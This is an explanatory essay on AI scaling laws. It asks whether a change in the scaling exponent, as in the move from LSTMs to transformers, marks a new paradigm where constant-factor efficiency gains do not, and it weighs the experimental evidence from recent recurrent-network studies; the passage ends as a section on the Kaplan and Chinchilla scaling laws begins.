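# Changes in the scaling exponent versus constant-factor gains as evidence of a new AI paradigm

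## What it means to steepen a scaling curve or to shift it

A scaling law is a formula that relates an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers usually measure performance by loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. They usually measure resources by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in a training run. As compute grows, loss falls along a smooth curve that holds over many orders of magnitude. AI companies therefore train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to forecast how well a much larger model will perform before they pay to train it.

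A better training method can change the scaling curve in two ways. It can reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every size, which shifts the whole curve sideways, or it can make the curve steeper, so that the reduction factor grows with the size of the training run. Some methods do a bit of both. This difference suggests a way to distinguish a fundamental insight, which would steepen the curve, from more engineering within the current paradigm, which would shift it.

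### The formula

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, write the law in a common form:

L(C) = E + A(C/C0)^(-γ)

Here L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because most sentences could continue in more than one way. C0 is a reference amount of compute that the researcher picks for convenience. A is the reducible loss (the part above E) at C0. The exponent γ (gamma) sets how quickly the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows.

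The formula describes compute-optimal models, whose developers split the compute between model size and training text in the way that gives the lowest loss. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2×10^20 FLOPs. Chen and colleagues give 10^25 FLOPs as the compute budget of a modern run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

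In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and fitted a scaling curve with an exponent of 0.093 and a floor of 1.9. They treat the floor as a property of the text, the same for every model trained on it. On their fit, a model trained with 10^18 FLOPs has a loss of about 3.7, of which 1.8 is reducible. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(-0.093), or about 0.81. At 10^20 FLOPs, beyond the range of their experiments, the same curve gives a reducible loss of 1.2 and a total loss of 3.1.

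Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

log(L − E) = log A − γ log(C/C0)

A is the height of the line at C0, and γ is its downward slope. Lowering A while γ stays the same gives a parallel line below the old one, which is equivalent to moving the old line left. Raising γ makes the line steeper. Two lines with different slopes always cross somewhere, so a method with a steeper line is worse than its rival at compute levels below the crossing. If E is not subtracted, even a perfect power law flattens as it nears the floor, and a reader can mistake that bend for a change in γ.

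### Compute-equivalent gain

Few people could say whether a fall in loss from 3.09 to 3.05 is large or negligible, so researchers ask how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. This ratio is called the compute-equivalent gain, or compute multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to reach the same result as the old method reaches with C. For example, a gain of 2 at 10^22 FLOPs means that the new method needs only 5×10^21.

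The measure goes back to a 2020 OpenAI paper by Hernandez and Brown. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* examined how much less compute was needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. The target was 79.1% "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A top-5 answer counts as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. Hernandez and Brown trained newer networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to reach the target. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and each pass used half as much compute. Over the seven years, the compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

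The figure of 44 depends partly on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and Hernandez and Brown note that stopping it there would have cut the measured gain to 30. A smoother schedule for the learning rate, which controls how large a correction the network makes at each step, often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four while hardly affecting their final accuracy.

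The larger difficulty in studying slopes is that a single accuracy target gives only one point on a curve. In Hernandez and Brown's comparisons, a network called VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet to reach every level of accuracy that AlexNet could reach, but it went on to a higher one. A measurement at AlexNet's level alone would count VGG-11 as a step backwards and miss its higher accuracy. Hernandez and Brown also checked a second, higher target, the accuracy of a 2015 network called ResNet-50. The compute needed to reach it had halved every 17 months, close to the 16 months for AlexNet's level. This is mild evidence that gains in image recognition did not depend much on the level chosen, though it rests on two targets and a handful of networks.

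The term "compute-equivalent gain" comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which compares techniques that developers add after the main training run, such as prompting a model to reason step by step or teaching it to use a calculator. These techniques improve scores on different tests in different units, so the paper converts each improvement into an equivalent increase in training compute. The method is to measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, with and without the technique, and then estimate the compute C' that a model without the technique would need to match the improved performance. The gain is C'/C. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a search engine and a calculator, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3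 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so Toolformer's gain on those tests is above 20.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledged two limits. First, a gain is specific to a particular test. They estimated that InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on human feedback, had a gain above 3,900 for following instructions and no gain on many other language tests. Second, a gain may depend on scale. They noted that step-by-step prompting typically helps bigger models more, but they did not try to quantify this and computed each gain at the scale the technique's inventors had used.

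Gundlach and colleagues address that second limit by defining the gain as a function, f, instead of a single number. A multiplier such as 44 or 20 is then the value of f at one level of compute. One measurement is enough if f is flat, but if f rises, a multiplier means little without the compute level at which it holds. f can also be undefined. If the old method's performance levels off, no amount of compute lets it reach a higher level, so f has no value there. Hernandez and Brown saw a milder version of this problem in new capabilities. Scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo might have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Compared with brute-force search, an older method, the factor becomes astronomical and loses most of its meaning. For such cases, they advised looking at the whole scaling curve.

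Researchers still often assume a flat f because it simplifies the arithmetic. As Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains in its newsletter, they multiply the gain by the physical compute to get "effective compute", the amount the old method would have needed. Hernandez and Brown did this for 2012 to 2018. The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold and efficiency at AlexNet's level had improved 25-fold, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They called the estimate speculative and thought 25 was probably too low. The calculation applies a gain measured on one small image classifier to training runs hundreds of thousands of times larger, which is safe only where the old and new lines are parallel. Epoch AI likewise cautions that its own diagram of a curve moving left is oversimplified, since the slope may change too.

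### How fast the gain grows

The formula for loss shows exactly how f behaves when the slope changes. Suppose that the old and new methods have the same floor E, as they should if they learn from the same text. At compute C the old method has a reducible loss of A_old(C/C0)^(-γold). The new method has to reach that value with compute C/f, so

A_old(C/C0)^(-γold) = A_new(C/(f·C0))^(-γnew)

Solving for f gives

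f(C) = k(C/C0)^(1 − γold/γnew), where k = (A_old/A_new)^(1/γnew)

If the two exponents are equal, the power on the right is zero and f equals k at every scale, which is a constant-factor gain. If the new exponent is larger, the power is positive and f grows with compute. Chen and colleagues plot the compute multiplier from their experiments against compute, and interpret a flat line as a constant-factor gain and a rising line as a change of exponent.

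The constant k is the gain at C0. If a method changes the exponent, k depends on which C0 the researcher chooses, so the method has no single "constant part". The exponents do not depend on that choice. The formula for k also shows that a small drop in loss can be equivalent to a large saving in compute. With γ at 0.093, cutting the reducible loss by 6% at every scale is equivalent to halving the compute needed to reach a given loss.

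Suppose an invention raises γ from 0.093 to 0.100, and the old and new curves meet at 10^18 FLOPs. The power is then 1 − 0.093/0.100, or 0.07. The table compares this gain with the gain from an invention that halves the compute needed for training at every scale.

| Compute with the old method (FLOPs) | Compute with the steeper method | Gain from the steeper curve | Gain from the constant improvement |
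|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4×10^16 | 0.72 | 2 |
| 10^18 | 10^18 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 10^20 | 7.2×10^19 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 2×10^22 | 10^22 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10^24 | 3.8×10^23 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 10^26 | 2.8×10^25 | 3.6 | 2 |

The constant improvement is better up to about 2×10^22 FLOPs, and above that the steeper curve is better by a growing margin. A laboratory that tested both at 10^16 FLOPs would find that the steeper method wastes compute, and might well drop it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest more generally that some algorithms may hurt performance in small experiments but help in large ones, and that researchers who test only at small scale will miss them.

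The growing gain is hard to see in the loss figures alone. With the fitted values of Gundlach and colleagues in the example, the steeper method's loss is lower than the old method's by about 0.04 at 10^20 FLOPs, 0.05 at 10^23 and 0.04 at 10^26, while the compute gain rises from 1.4 to 3.6. Both curves are flattening towards the same floor, so closing a fixed difference in loss takes more and more compute. Chen and colleagues also say that differences in exponent show up most clearly in compute multipliers.

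The function f starts from the compute that the old method uses, while the recipe of Davidson and colleagues starts from the compute used for the improved model. The two give the same number when the gain is constant, but differ when it grows with compute. For example, a company that uses 10^26 FLOPs with the steeper method gets a model that would have needed about 4×10^26 with the old one, a gain of 4.0 where the table has 3.6. The discrepancy is small here but widens with the difference in slope.

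### The exponent criterion

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked what would follow if people built artificial general intelligence (AGI) without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AGI and gave it a probability of more than 10%. The question mattered to him because of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people wish. If scaling up known techniques is enough to produce AGI, researchers already know roughly what kind of system they will have to align and can start work. If AGI requires a new insight, they have less to go on, although Christiano expected a good part of the alignment work done on known techniques to carry over.

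His condition depends on what counts as a new idea, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Language models have changed in many details since 2016, and well-informed people can disagree about whether a given change was fundamental. The exponent criterion offers a way to settle such disputes by experiment. Under this criterion, an insight is fundamental if it raises γ and engineering if it only lowers A, however large the gain.

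The best argument for the criterion is that more chips can replace a constant-factor gain, but no fixed multiple of chips can replace a higher exponent. If a method makes training ten times cheaper, a company could have reached the same result by buying ten times as many chips or by waiting for cheaper ones. As long as the power laws hold, a method with a higher exponent is worth more than any given multiplier at a large enough scale.

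Computer scientists have long judged algorithms this way. Hernandez and Brown give the example of sorting a list of n items. Many simple methods take a number of steps that grows with the square of n, while quicksort takes on average a number proportional to n log n. For a thousand items, the simple methods take roughly a million steps and quicksort takes ten thousand. For a million items, they take roughly a trillion and quicksort takes twenty million. A faster chip or tidier code speeds up either method by a constant factor without changing the growth rate, so the standard notation drops constant factors. Quicksort counts as a better idea because the number of steps it needs grows more slowly as the list gets longer.

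The analogy carries over to scaling laws quite exactly. Turned around, the formula for loss gives the compute needed to reach a chosen loss:

C = C0(A/(L − E))^(1/γ)

If difficulty is measured as the inverse of the reducible loss, the compute required grows as difficulty to the power 1/γ. This power is about 10.75 for the old method (γ = 0.093) and 10 for the new one (γ = 0.100), so halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times more compute with the old method and about 1,000 times more with the new one. In computer science terms, raising γ therefore lowers the order of growth, while lowering A improves the constant factor.

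Hernandez and Brown thought this kind of analysis impractical for deep learning, because neural networks find approximate solutions and nobody had a clear measure of how hard the problem was. Loss now serves as such a measure, at least for predicting text. But a scaling exponent is fitted to a limited range of experiments, whereas quicksort's order of growth is proven for lists of every length. The size of the change also matters. Going from n² to n log n nearly halves the exponent, while going from an exponent of 10.75 to 10 reduces it by 7%.

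Because the change in γ is so small, the steeper method in the example overtakes a constant tenfold gain only at about 2×10^32 FLOPs, some two million times the compute in the last row of the table. That is too far away to matter to any company. A defender of the criterion can fairly answer that it is meant to sort insights by kind, not by usefulness. But then a "fundamental" insight in this sense can be less useful than a good piece of engineering at every scale anyone will reach. To pick out large advances, the criterion also needs a threshold for how much γ must rise and over what range of compute.

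Researchers already consider a change in the exponent more important than a constant-factor gain. Chen and colleagues write that constant improvements are more common and that a change in the exponent "could be transformative". According to conventional wisdom, they say, changes to a network's architecture generally affect only the constants, but they dispute this based on their own experiments. Gundlach and colleagues find that the largest efficiency gains came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. The standard example is the move to the transformer, and they suggest that future progress may likewise depend on "fundamentally new architectures". Treating an exponent change as evidence of a new paradigm would at least pick out something unusual if such changes are as rare as conventional wisdom holds, but the criterion loses much of its appeal if ordinary design changes produce them.

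### Changing what developers scale

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, draws the distinction between steepening and shifting a curve differently in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He wrote it just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models that came close to American ones at a lower cost. He describes three dynamics in AI development. The first is scaling laws, under which a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of some important set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

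Amodei calls the second dynamic "shifting the curve". Companies constantly find compute multipliers, many of about 1.2, some of about 2 and occasionally one of about 10. A multiplier of 2 halves the cost of the 40% model to $5 million and of the 60% model to $50 million. Cost falls by the same factor at both levels, so his example shows a constant-factor gain. He guessed that such shifts together were cutting the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year. Companies spend the savings on training better models, so their total spending still rises.

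The third dynamic is "shifting the paradigm", in which developers change what they scale or add a new kind of scaling. From 2020 to 2023, they mainly scaled pretraining on internet text. In 2024, they also began to scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach models to reason through mathematics and coding problems before answering.

The two tests can give different results for the same invention. Under the exponent criterion, a new way to pretrain transformers that raised γ would be a fundamental insight. Amodei would presumably treat it as one more change to the curve, since developers would still be scaling pretraining and his scheme has no separate category for a change of slope. He does count reinforcement learning for reasoning as a new paradigm, but the horizontal axis of its curve is the compute spent on the new stage of training, so the curve has no exponent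 comparable to γ in the old law.

Gains over the old method can be measured by plotting both stages against total compute, but the result may overstate the new method's advantage. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that raising spending on the reinforcement learning stage from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains, because every company was still early on the new curve. A tenfold increase costs little when spending starts that low. Rapid progress just after a change of paradigm can therefore come from a company's position on the new curve, so it is weak evidence that the new curve is steeper.

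Amodei's test needs no curve fitting, so anyone who knows where the compute goes can apply it. It also fits the ordinary use of "paradigm" better than a change in the second decimal place of γ does, and it separates novelty from engineering skill. DeepSeek-V3, a pretrained model, impressed Amodei as engineering, but its cost was about what he would have expected from the existing trend. He found R1, which added the reasoning stage, much less interesting as engineering, although R1, not V3, belonged to the new paradigm. The test's weakness is that someone has to judge when the thing being scaled has changed enough, and Amodei's own wording is that it "changes a bit". Reinforcement learning was decades old by 2024, so a new paradigm in Amodei's sense does not have to contain a new idea about intelligence in Christiano's sense.

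An example from biology also links a change of slope to something deeper. At the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, showed a graph of brain mass against body mass in animals. *an observation on self play*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the animals follow a straight line, but that the hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, follow a line with a different slope, whose steepness seems to suggest that something qualitatively different happened in their evolution. The graph is weak evidence about AI because it compares species, only a few of them hominids, and cannot show whether one change in brain design or many small ones changed the slope. The post infers that machine learning has several scaling laws and that researchers have identified only the first. That is closer to Amodei's idea of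 finding something new to scale than to raising γ in the law they already have.

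## From LSTMs to transformers: an efficiency gain that grows with compute

The best-known candidate for a change of slope in pretraining is the transformer, a 2017 architecture that displaced the LSTM (long short-term memory) network, invented in 1997. Gundlach and colleagues trained both and found a scaling exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. With those exponents, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. But the models they trained were tiny, and some newer networks that work more like an LSTM have slopes close to the transformer's. So the transformer probably steepened the curve, but attention, the mechanism it is famous for, may not be the reason.

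### How the two networks use context

An LSTM goes through a text one token at a time and carries along a memory of fixed size, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, give the update for a common variant, which for a single number c in the list is

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + (1 − f_t) · z_t

Here z_t is new content, computed from the current token and the network's previous output. The forget gate f_t, a value between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old content the network keeps. If f_t stays at 0.9, 0.5% of a stored value is left after 50 tokens. At 0.99, about 60% is left, but new content enters with a weight of 1%. The network learns to vary the gate from token to token, so it can keep a name and ignore a comma. But everything it might need later still has to fit into the same list.

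A transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier token and looks up the ones it needs. This lookup is attention. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The output at position t is a weighted average of the values of all tokens up to that point:

output_t = Σ_(s≤t) softmax_s(q_t · k_s / √d) v_s

The product q_t · k_s measures how well the query of the current token matches the key of token s, and d is the length of the lists. The softmax function turns the matches into positive weights that add up to 1. A token 1,000 positions back is as easy to reach as the one just before, so a name at the top of a page can directly affect how the model interprets a pronoun at the bottom. The drawback is the amount of computation, since a text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs to compare, and doubling its length quadruples that number.

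Attention also suits modern chips. During training the whole text is available in advance, so a transformer can process all positions at once, whereas an LSTM has to finish one token before starting the next. Danieli and colleagues call this a key reason for the transformer's rapid adoption. Processing positions in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, so a comparison in FLOPs doesn't capture this advantage.

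*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers with equal numbers of parameters, trained on the same web text with 1,024 tokens of context. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of the context as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens, where there was more earlier text to use, as one would expect from their fixed-size memory. This does not show that the two networks have different compute exponents, because the paper matched them by parameter count and not by training compute.

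### Measuring the slopes

Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers and LSTMs by compute. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on C4, a large collection of web pages, using 40 tokens per parameter. Each training example was only 128 tokens long.

The LSTM followed a strong recipe from 2017, with a single layer. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two layers, which gave a higher loss at every size and a lower exponent. They removed the recipe's dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to stop it from memorising its training data. With so much text, there was little risk of memorising, and in one test removing dropout cut the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

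The learning rate can determine which type of network performs better, so they tuned it separately for each type. At each of 11 widths, they tried eight rates in short runs on 5% of the usual amount of data and estimated the best rate by fitting a parabola to the results. They then fitted a formula for the best rate as a function of model size and used it to set the rate for the full runs.

For the final fit, they took the lowest loss each type of network reached at each level of compute, from 10^16 FLOPs upwards, and subtracted the irreducible loss of 1.9. They also fitted an early-style transformer, described below. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents.

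| Network | Scaling exponent | Extra compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 1,700-fold |
| Early-style transformer | 0.089 | 2,400-fold |
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 | 31,000-fold |

The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 (a total loss of 5.3), and 29 times less to reach a reducible loss of 2.5. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the lines to the compute levels of 2017, the gain was about 77-fold. They note that this is slightly above earlier estimates, which include a 60-fold gain from a statistical study of historical models and a 20- to 50-fold gain at around 10^19 FLOPs.

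Most of this growth lies outside the measured range. By the usual rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token, the largest LSTM used about 10^17 FLOPs and the largest transformer about twice that. On the fitted line, an LSTM would need roughly 8×10^17 FLOPs to reach a reducible loss of 2.5, so the 29-fold gain appears to rest on an LSTM with eight times the compute of the largest one trained. The 77-fold gain rests on one with several hundred times that compute. The 7.9-fold gain is extrapolated in the other direction, since a transformer reaches that loss with about 10^15 FLOPs, below the start of the fit. The individual training curves give a 5.9-fold gain there instead. Between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOPs, where LSTM runs support the line, the gain roughly doubles, from about 8 to about 16. This is good evidence that the gain grows with compute, but it covers only one order of magnitude.

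The early-style transformer serves as a control. Gundlach and colleagues made it by reverting four changes to the modern version that became standard after 2017: the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer), the method of keeping signals at a stable size, the way the network encodes word order, and the schedule for lowering the learning rate. These six years of refinements made training only about 1.3 times more efficient and raised the exponent from 0.089 to 0.093, whereas the move from the LSTM to the transformer raised it by more than a third.

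The exponents 0.089 and 0.093 differ by more than the statistical error of either fit. Taken literally, this gap means that the combined gain grows by about 10% with every tenfold increase in compute. The exponent criterion would need a threshold above 0.004 to exclude these adjustments.

### Earlier studies of architecture and slope

Several earlier studies had suggested that a better architecture shifts the scaling curve without changing its slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) and a machine translation study by Bansal et al. (2022).

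These results conflict less with the LSTM experiment than they seem to. Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, describes the stable exponents that Bansal and colleagues found as data-scaling exponents, which give the fall in loss as the training text grows. Scaling laws often have separate terms for model size N and data D:

L = E + aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

If a developer splits compute optimally between model size and data, the exponent for compute is αβ/(α+β), where α is the exponent for model size and β is the exponent for data. A new architecture could therefore steepen the compute curve by raising α without changing β, and a study of data scaling alone would not detect the change.

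By contrast, Droppo and Elibol (2021) found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs in speech modelling. This is the closest precedent because it compares the same two kinds of network. Tay and colleagues (2022) pretrained many architectures on language under matched conditions. According to Wang's summary, the scaling curves depended on the architecture, and the ranking of architectures changed with scale. That change suggests different slopes, although Gundlach and colleagues describe the study's results for one type of architecture as noisy.

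Wang also lists newer cases outside ordinary language modelling. In networks that predict the forces between atoms, building the symmetries of physical space into the architecture changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute. On artificial languages with a nested structure, convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring symbols step by step, scaled faster than transformers. In both cases the slope depended on how well the network's design matched the structure of the task. This makes it less surprising that the transformer could have a steeper slope than the LSTM on ordinary text, and another architecture might have a steeper slope still.

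The older studies fit a pattern in which most design changes barely affect the slope and a few affect it more. Gundlach and colleagues found both kinds of change in one experiment.

### Weak points of the LSTM comparison

Exponents from different laboratories are hard to compare. Gundlach and colleagues point out that another group, using the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and slightly different text, found exponents of 0.092 to 0.106 for transformers. The Chinchilla study of 2022, which used a different tokenizer and different text, found 0.154. The gap between 0.093 and 0.154 is more than twice the gap between the LSTM and the transformer, even though the architecture is the same. An exponent is informative only when compared with another from the same experiment, so it matters that this one comparison is fair.

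The transformers became deeper as they became wider, up to 16 layers, while the LSTM always had one. Both networks also contain a vocabulary table, with a list of numbers for each of 50,257 tokens. In the largest LSTM, this table accounts for about 19.3 of the 20.5 million parameters, which leaves little more than one million for the recurrent layer that stores information about earlier tokens. The largest transformer has about 16 million parameters outside its table. Enlarging the LSTM in this experiment therefore mostly enlarged its vocabulary table, and that alone might flatten its curve.

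Kaplan and colleagues give some reason to suspect this. They found that a transformer's depth hardly matters at a given size, except that models with fewer than two layers did not follow the trend, and they left one-layer networks out of their compute fits. The two-layer LSTM's poor results only partly count against the suspicion, because plain LSTMs are hard to stack. Transformers have components that make stacking easier, such as residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

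A recurrent network learns by passing corrections backwards through its steps. Gundlach and colleagues followed the 2017 recipe and stopped this after 32 tokens, so their LSTM had no direct training signal for keeping information longer than that, while the transformer could learn from all 128 tokens of each example. But the short examples may also have helped the LSTM, because Kaplan and colleagues had found it weakest deep into a context of 1,024 tokens. These runs don't show which effect is larger.

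Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs, and they accept that extensive tuning at every model size might improve the LSTM's exponent. Researchers across the field have spent years tuning transformers in this way. Gundlach and colleagues use SGD, the simplest training algorithm, as an example of how a poorly tuned baseline can mislead. Researchers long thought SGD was inherently worse for transformers than the more elaborate Adam, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with the right settings.

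Small errors in the slope produce large errors when the line is extended. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOPs to its measured value. Their estimate of total algorithmic progress up to 2023 then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, with a central value of 3,360-fold. The same change would put the 77-fold gain for 2017 between about 45-fold and 135-fold.

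Revisions to the paper have had similar effects. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, still quotes gains of about 6, 28 and 91 from an earlier version, while the current version gives 7.9, 29 and 77. In an abstract presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, Gundlach and colleagues estimated total progress at 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. The direction of the result has not changed, and Droppo and Elibol found the same direction in speech. It is reasonable to believe that the kind of LSTMs people used before 2017 scaled worse than transformers, but any estimate of how much worse at the scales companies now use is close to a guess.

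### Recurrent models since 2024

If attention produced the steeper slope, networks without it should still have the shallower one. Researchers have since returned to recurrent networks, which have a fixed-size memory like the LSTM's, because their compute per token does not grow with the length of the text. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of this prediction. The xLSTM is a redesigned LSTM whose training can run in parallel, and the paper's authors include its inventors, among them Sepp Hochreiter, who also co-invented the LSTM. The paper reports 672 training runs on models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The largest run used 8.5×10^22 FLOPs, nearly a million times as much compute as the largest LSTM in the experiment of Gundlach and colleagues.

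The scaling exponents were almost equal. At 22 tokens per parameter, close to the compute-optimal ratio for transformers, the exponent was 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for the xLSTM. At 550 tokens per parameter, the exponents were 0.049 and 0.047. The xLSTM had the lower loss at equal compute over the whole range.

Beck and colleagues fitted these lines without subtracting an irreducible loss, so their exponents are not directly comparable with 0.067 and 0.093. This may also explain part of the remaining difference between the xLSTM and the transformer, since the xLSTM's curve was closer to the irreducible loss and would therefore look flatter. Even taken at face value, exponents of 0.050 and 0.047 imply that the transformer's compute efficiency relative to the xLSTM would rise by only about 15% for every tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 90% relative to the old LSTM.

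The xLSTM reaches a lower loss because the same compute can train a larger xLSTM than transformer. Recurrence takes less compute than attention at the context length Beck and colleagues used, 8,192 tokens, and they found that this advantage grows with context length. When they plotted the loss of compute-optimal models against model size, xLSTMs and transformers fell close to a single line. They did not test the models on practical tasks. They also have a stake in the xLSTM and chose the recipes for both types of model, although their transformer results for the best model size agree closely with those of an independent group.

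Danieli and colleagues at Apple found a way to train LSTMs in parallel. An LSTM's steps normally have to run in sequence, since each depends on the one before. The team treated all the steps of a text as one large system of equations and solved it by Newton's method, which starts from a guess and repeatedly corrects it. Three rounds of correction were enough, and a chip can work on all positions at once in each round. This made training up to 665 times faster than the step-by-step method and allowed them to train LSTMs with 7 billion parameters.

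They compared the LSTM with a transformer and with Mamba2, a recurrent network whose memory update is simple enough to run in parallel without such methods. All models of a given size trained on the same amount of text, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. The table shows their results as loss, converted from perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss).

| Approximate parameters | Transformer | Adapted LSTM | Mamba2 |
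|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 2.83 | 2.91 | 2.80 |
| 1 billion | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| 2.9 billion | 2.40 | 2.39 | 2.32 |
| 7 billion | 2.26 | 2.21 | 2.15 |

The LSTM had a higher loss than the transformer at the smallest model size but a lower loss at the largest. Its loss fell by 0.70 between those sizes, compared with 0.58 for the transformer and 0.65 for Mamba2. If the pattern of the small experiment had continued, the LSTM would have fallen further behind as the models grew.

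Danieli and colleagues' results are weaker evidence than the xLSTM study because they fitted no exponents and trained each type of network at only four sizes, with a brief search for good settings at each. A transformer that was poorly tuned at the largest size would produce the same pattern. Lower loss also did not always bring better answers. At 7 billion parameters, the LSTM did better than the transformer on a set of hard school science questions but worse on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

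Other work from 2026 is less favourable to recurrent networks. According to *2Mamba2Furious* (2026), Mamba and a related design called DeltaNet are clearly better than the simplest networks of this family but still less accurate than full attention. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that adding some attention layers to a purely recurrent stack often lowers its loss but slows training. With 32,000 tokens of context, a training step took 0.96 seconds for the pure stack, 1.56 for the mixture and 3.37 for a network that used attention throughout. These comparisons concern the height of the loss curve more than its slope, so they can be correct even if the slopes are equal. They do conflict with Mamba2's lead over the transformer in the Apple experiment, and the quality of the transformer baseline is an obvious possible explanation.

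### What made the curve steeper

Danieli and colleagues simplified the original LSTM by cutting the links between the numbers in its memory, which kept the equations manageable. Each number is updated from its own past value and the current token. They improved the architecture around the memory by replacing the attention in a transformer with this LSTM. The resulting models had 24 to 32 layers with residual connections. A feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, followed every recurrent step. The researchers also added two components from Mamba. The xLSTM likewise alternates recurrent layers with feed-forward ones.

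The results from both networks suggest that the transformer's slope does not depend on attention, at least when the measure is average loss on ordinary text. The slope more likely comes from the deep stack of layers introduced along with attention, perhaps together with better training recipes. The small experiment is compatible with this, because its LSTM lacked both the stack and attention. But the evidence is indirect. None of these studies ran the decisive test, which would add depth, residual connections, feed-forward layers and attention to the single-layer LSTM one at a time, and fit a slope on the same text after each addition.

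Parallel training cannot change a slope measured in FLOPs, but it probably mattered because recurrent networks large enough to show how they scale were impractical to train without it. The LSTM's reputation for scaling badly thus comes partly from years when training large ones wasn't feasible.

Attention still carries information from distant text, which average loss hardly reflects. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary transformer with six hybrids, in which every second layer used a more efficient mechanism, either recurrence or attention limited to nearby tokens. The fitted curves for loss on ordinary text nearly coincided. Restricting the efficient layers of trained hybrids to about the last 2,048 tokens made little difference to predictions that depend on distant text, but restricting the full-attention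 layers made those predictions much worse. The recurrent layers could in principle have carried information from any distance, but they carried little from distant text. Half of the layers in every hybrid had full attention, so the experiment cannot show how well a purely recurrent network would have learned to use distant text.

Such a network, however, has an unavoidable limit on how much it can recall. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) finds that Mamba's ability to recall stored pairs of items depends on the width of the network and the size of its memory, and that more of one can make up for less of the other. A transformer's store of past tokens, by contrast, grows with the text. This difference can matter a great deal for a task such as finding one clause in a long contract, but it affects so few tokens that the average loss barely changes.

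This complicates the exponent criterion. The move from LSTMs to transformers is its standard example, and the measured slopes meet the criterion. But the criterion applies to all the changes together, and the part most people would call the insight may have contributed little to the change in exponent. Most of that change may have come from residual connections and deep stacking, which look more like engineering.

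The results of Danieli and colleagues also weaken Forethought's argument that such discoveries are hard to miss. Forethought supposes that nobody had found the transformer by 2026. Even an awful implementation might then be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one, so somebody would soon notice. This argument depends on the LSTM staying as it was in 2017. But researchers would have had nine more years to improve it, and the results suggest that they could have closed most of the gap without using attention.

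## From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's scaling law: how a curve fit can mislead

The transformer's growing advantage came from replacing one kind of network with another. In 2022, AI developers found another saving that grows with compute, this time by training smaller models on more text. Their finding corrected a rule that Kaplan and colleagues had published two years earlier. Both the old rule and the new one came from fitted curves, and later researchers found errors in both sets of fits. The episode is a good test of the exponent criterion because the network did not change, and neither did the law relating its loss to size and data.

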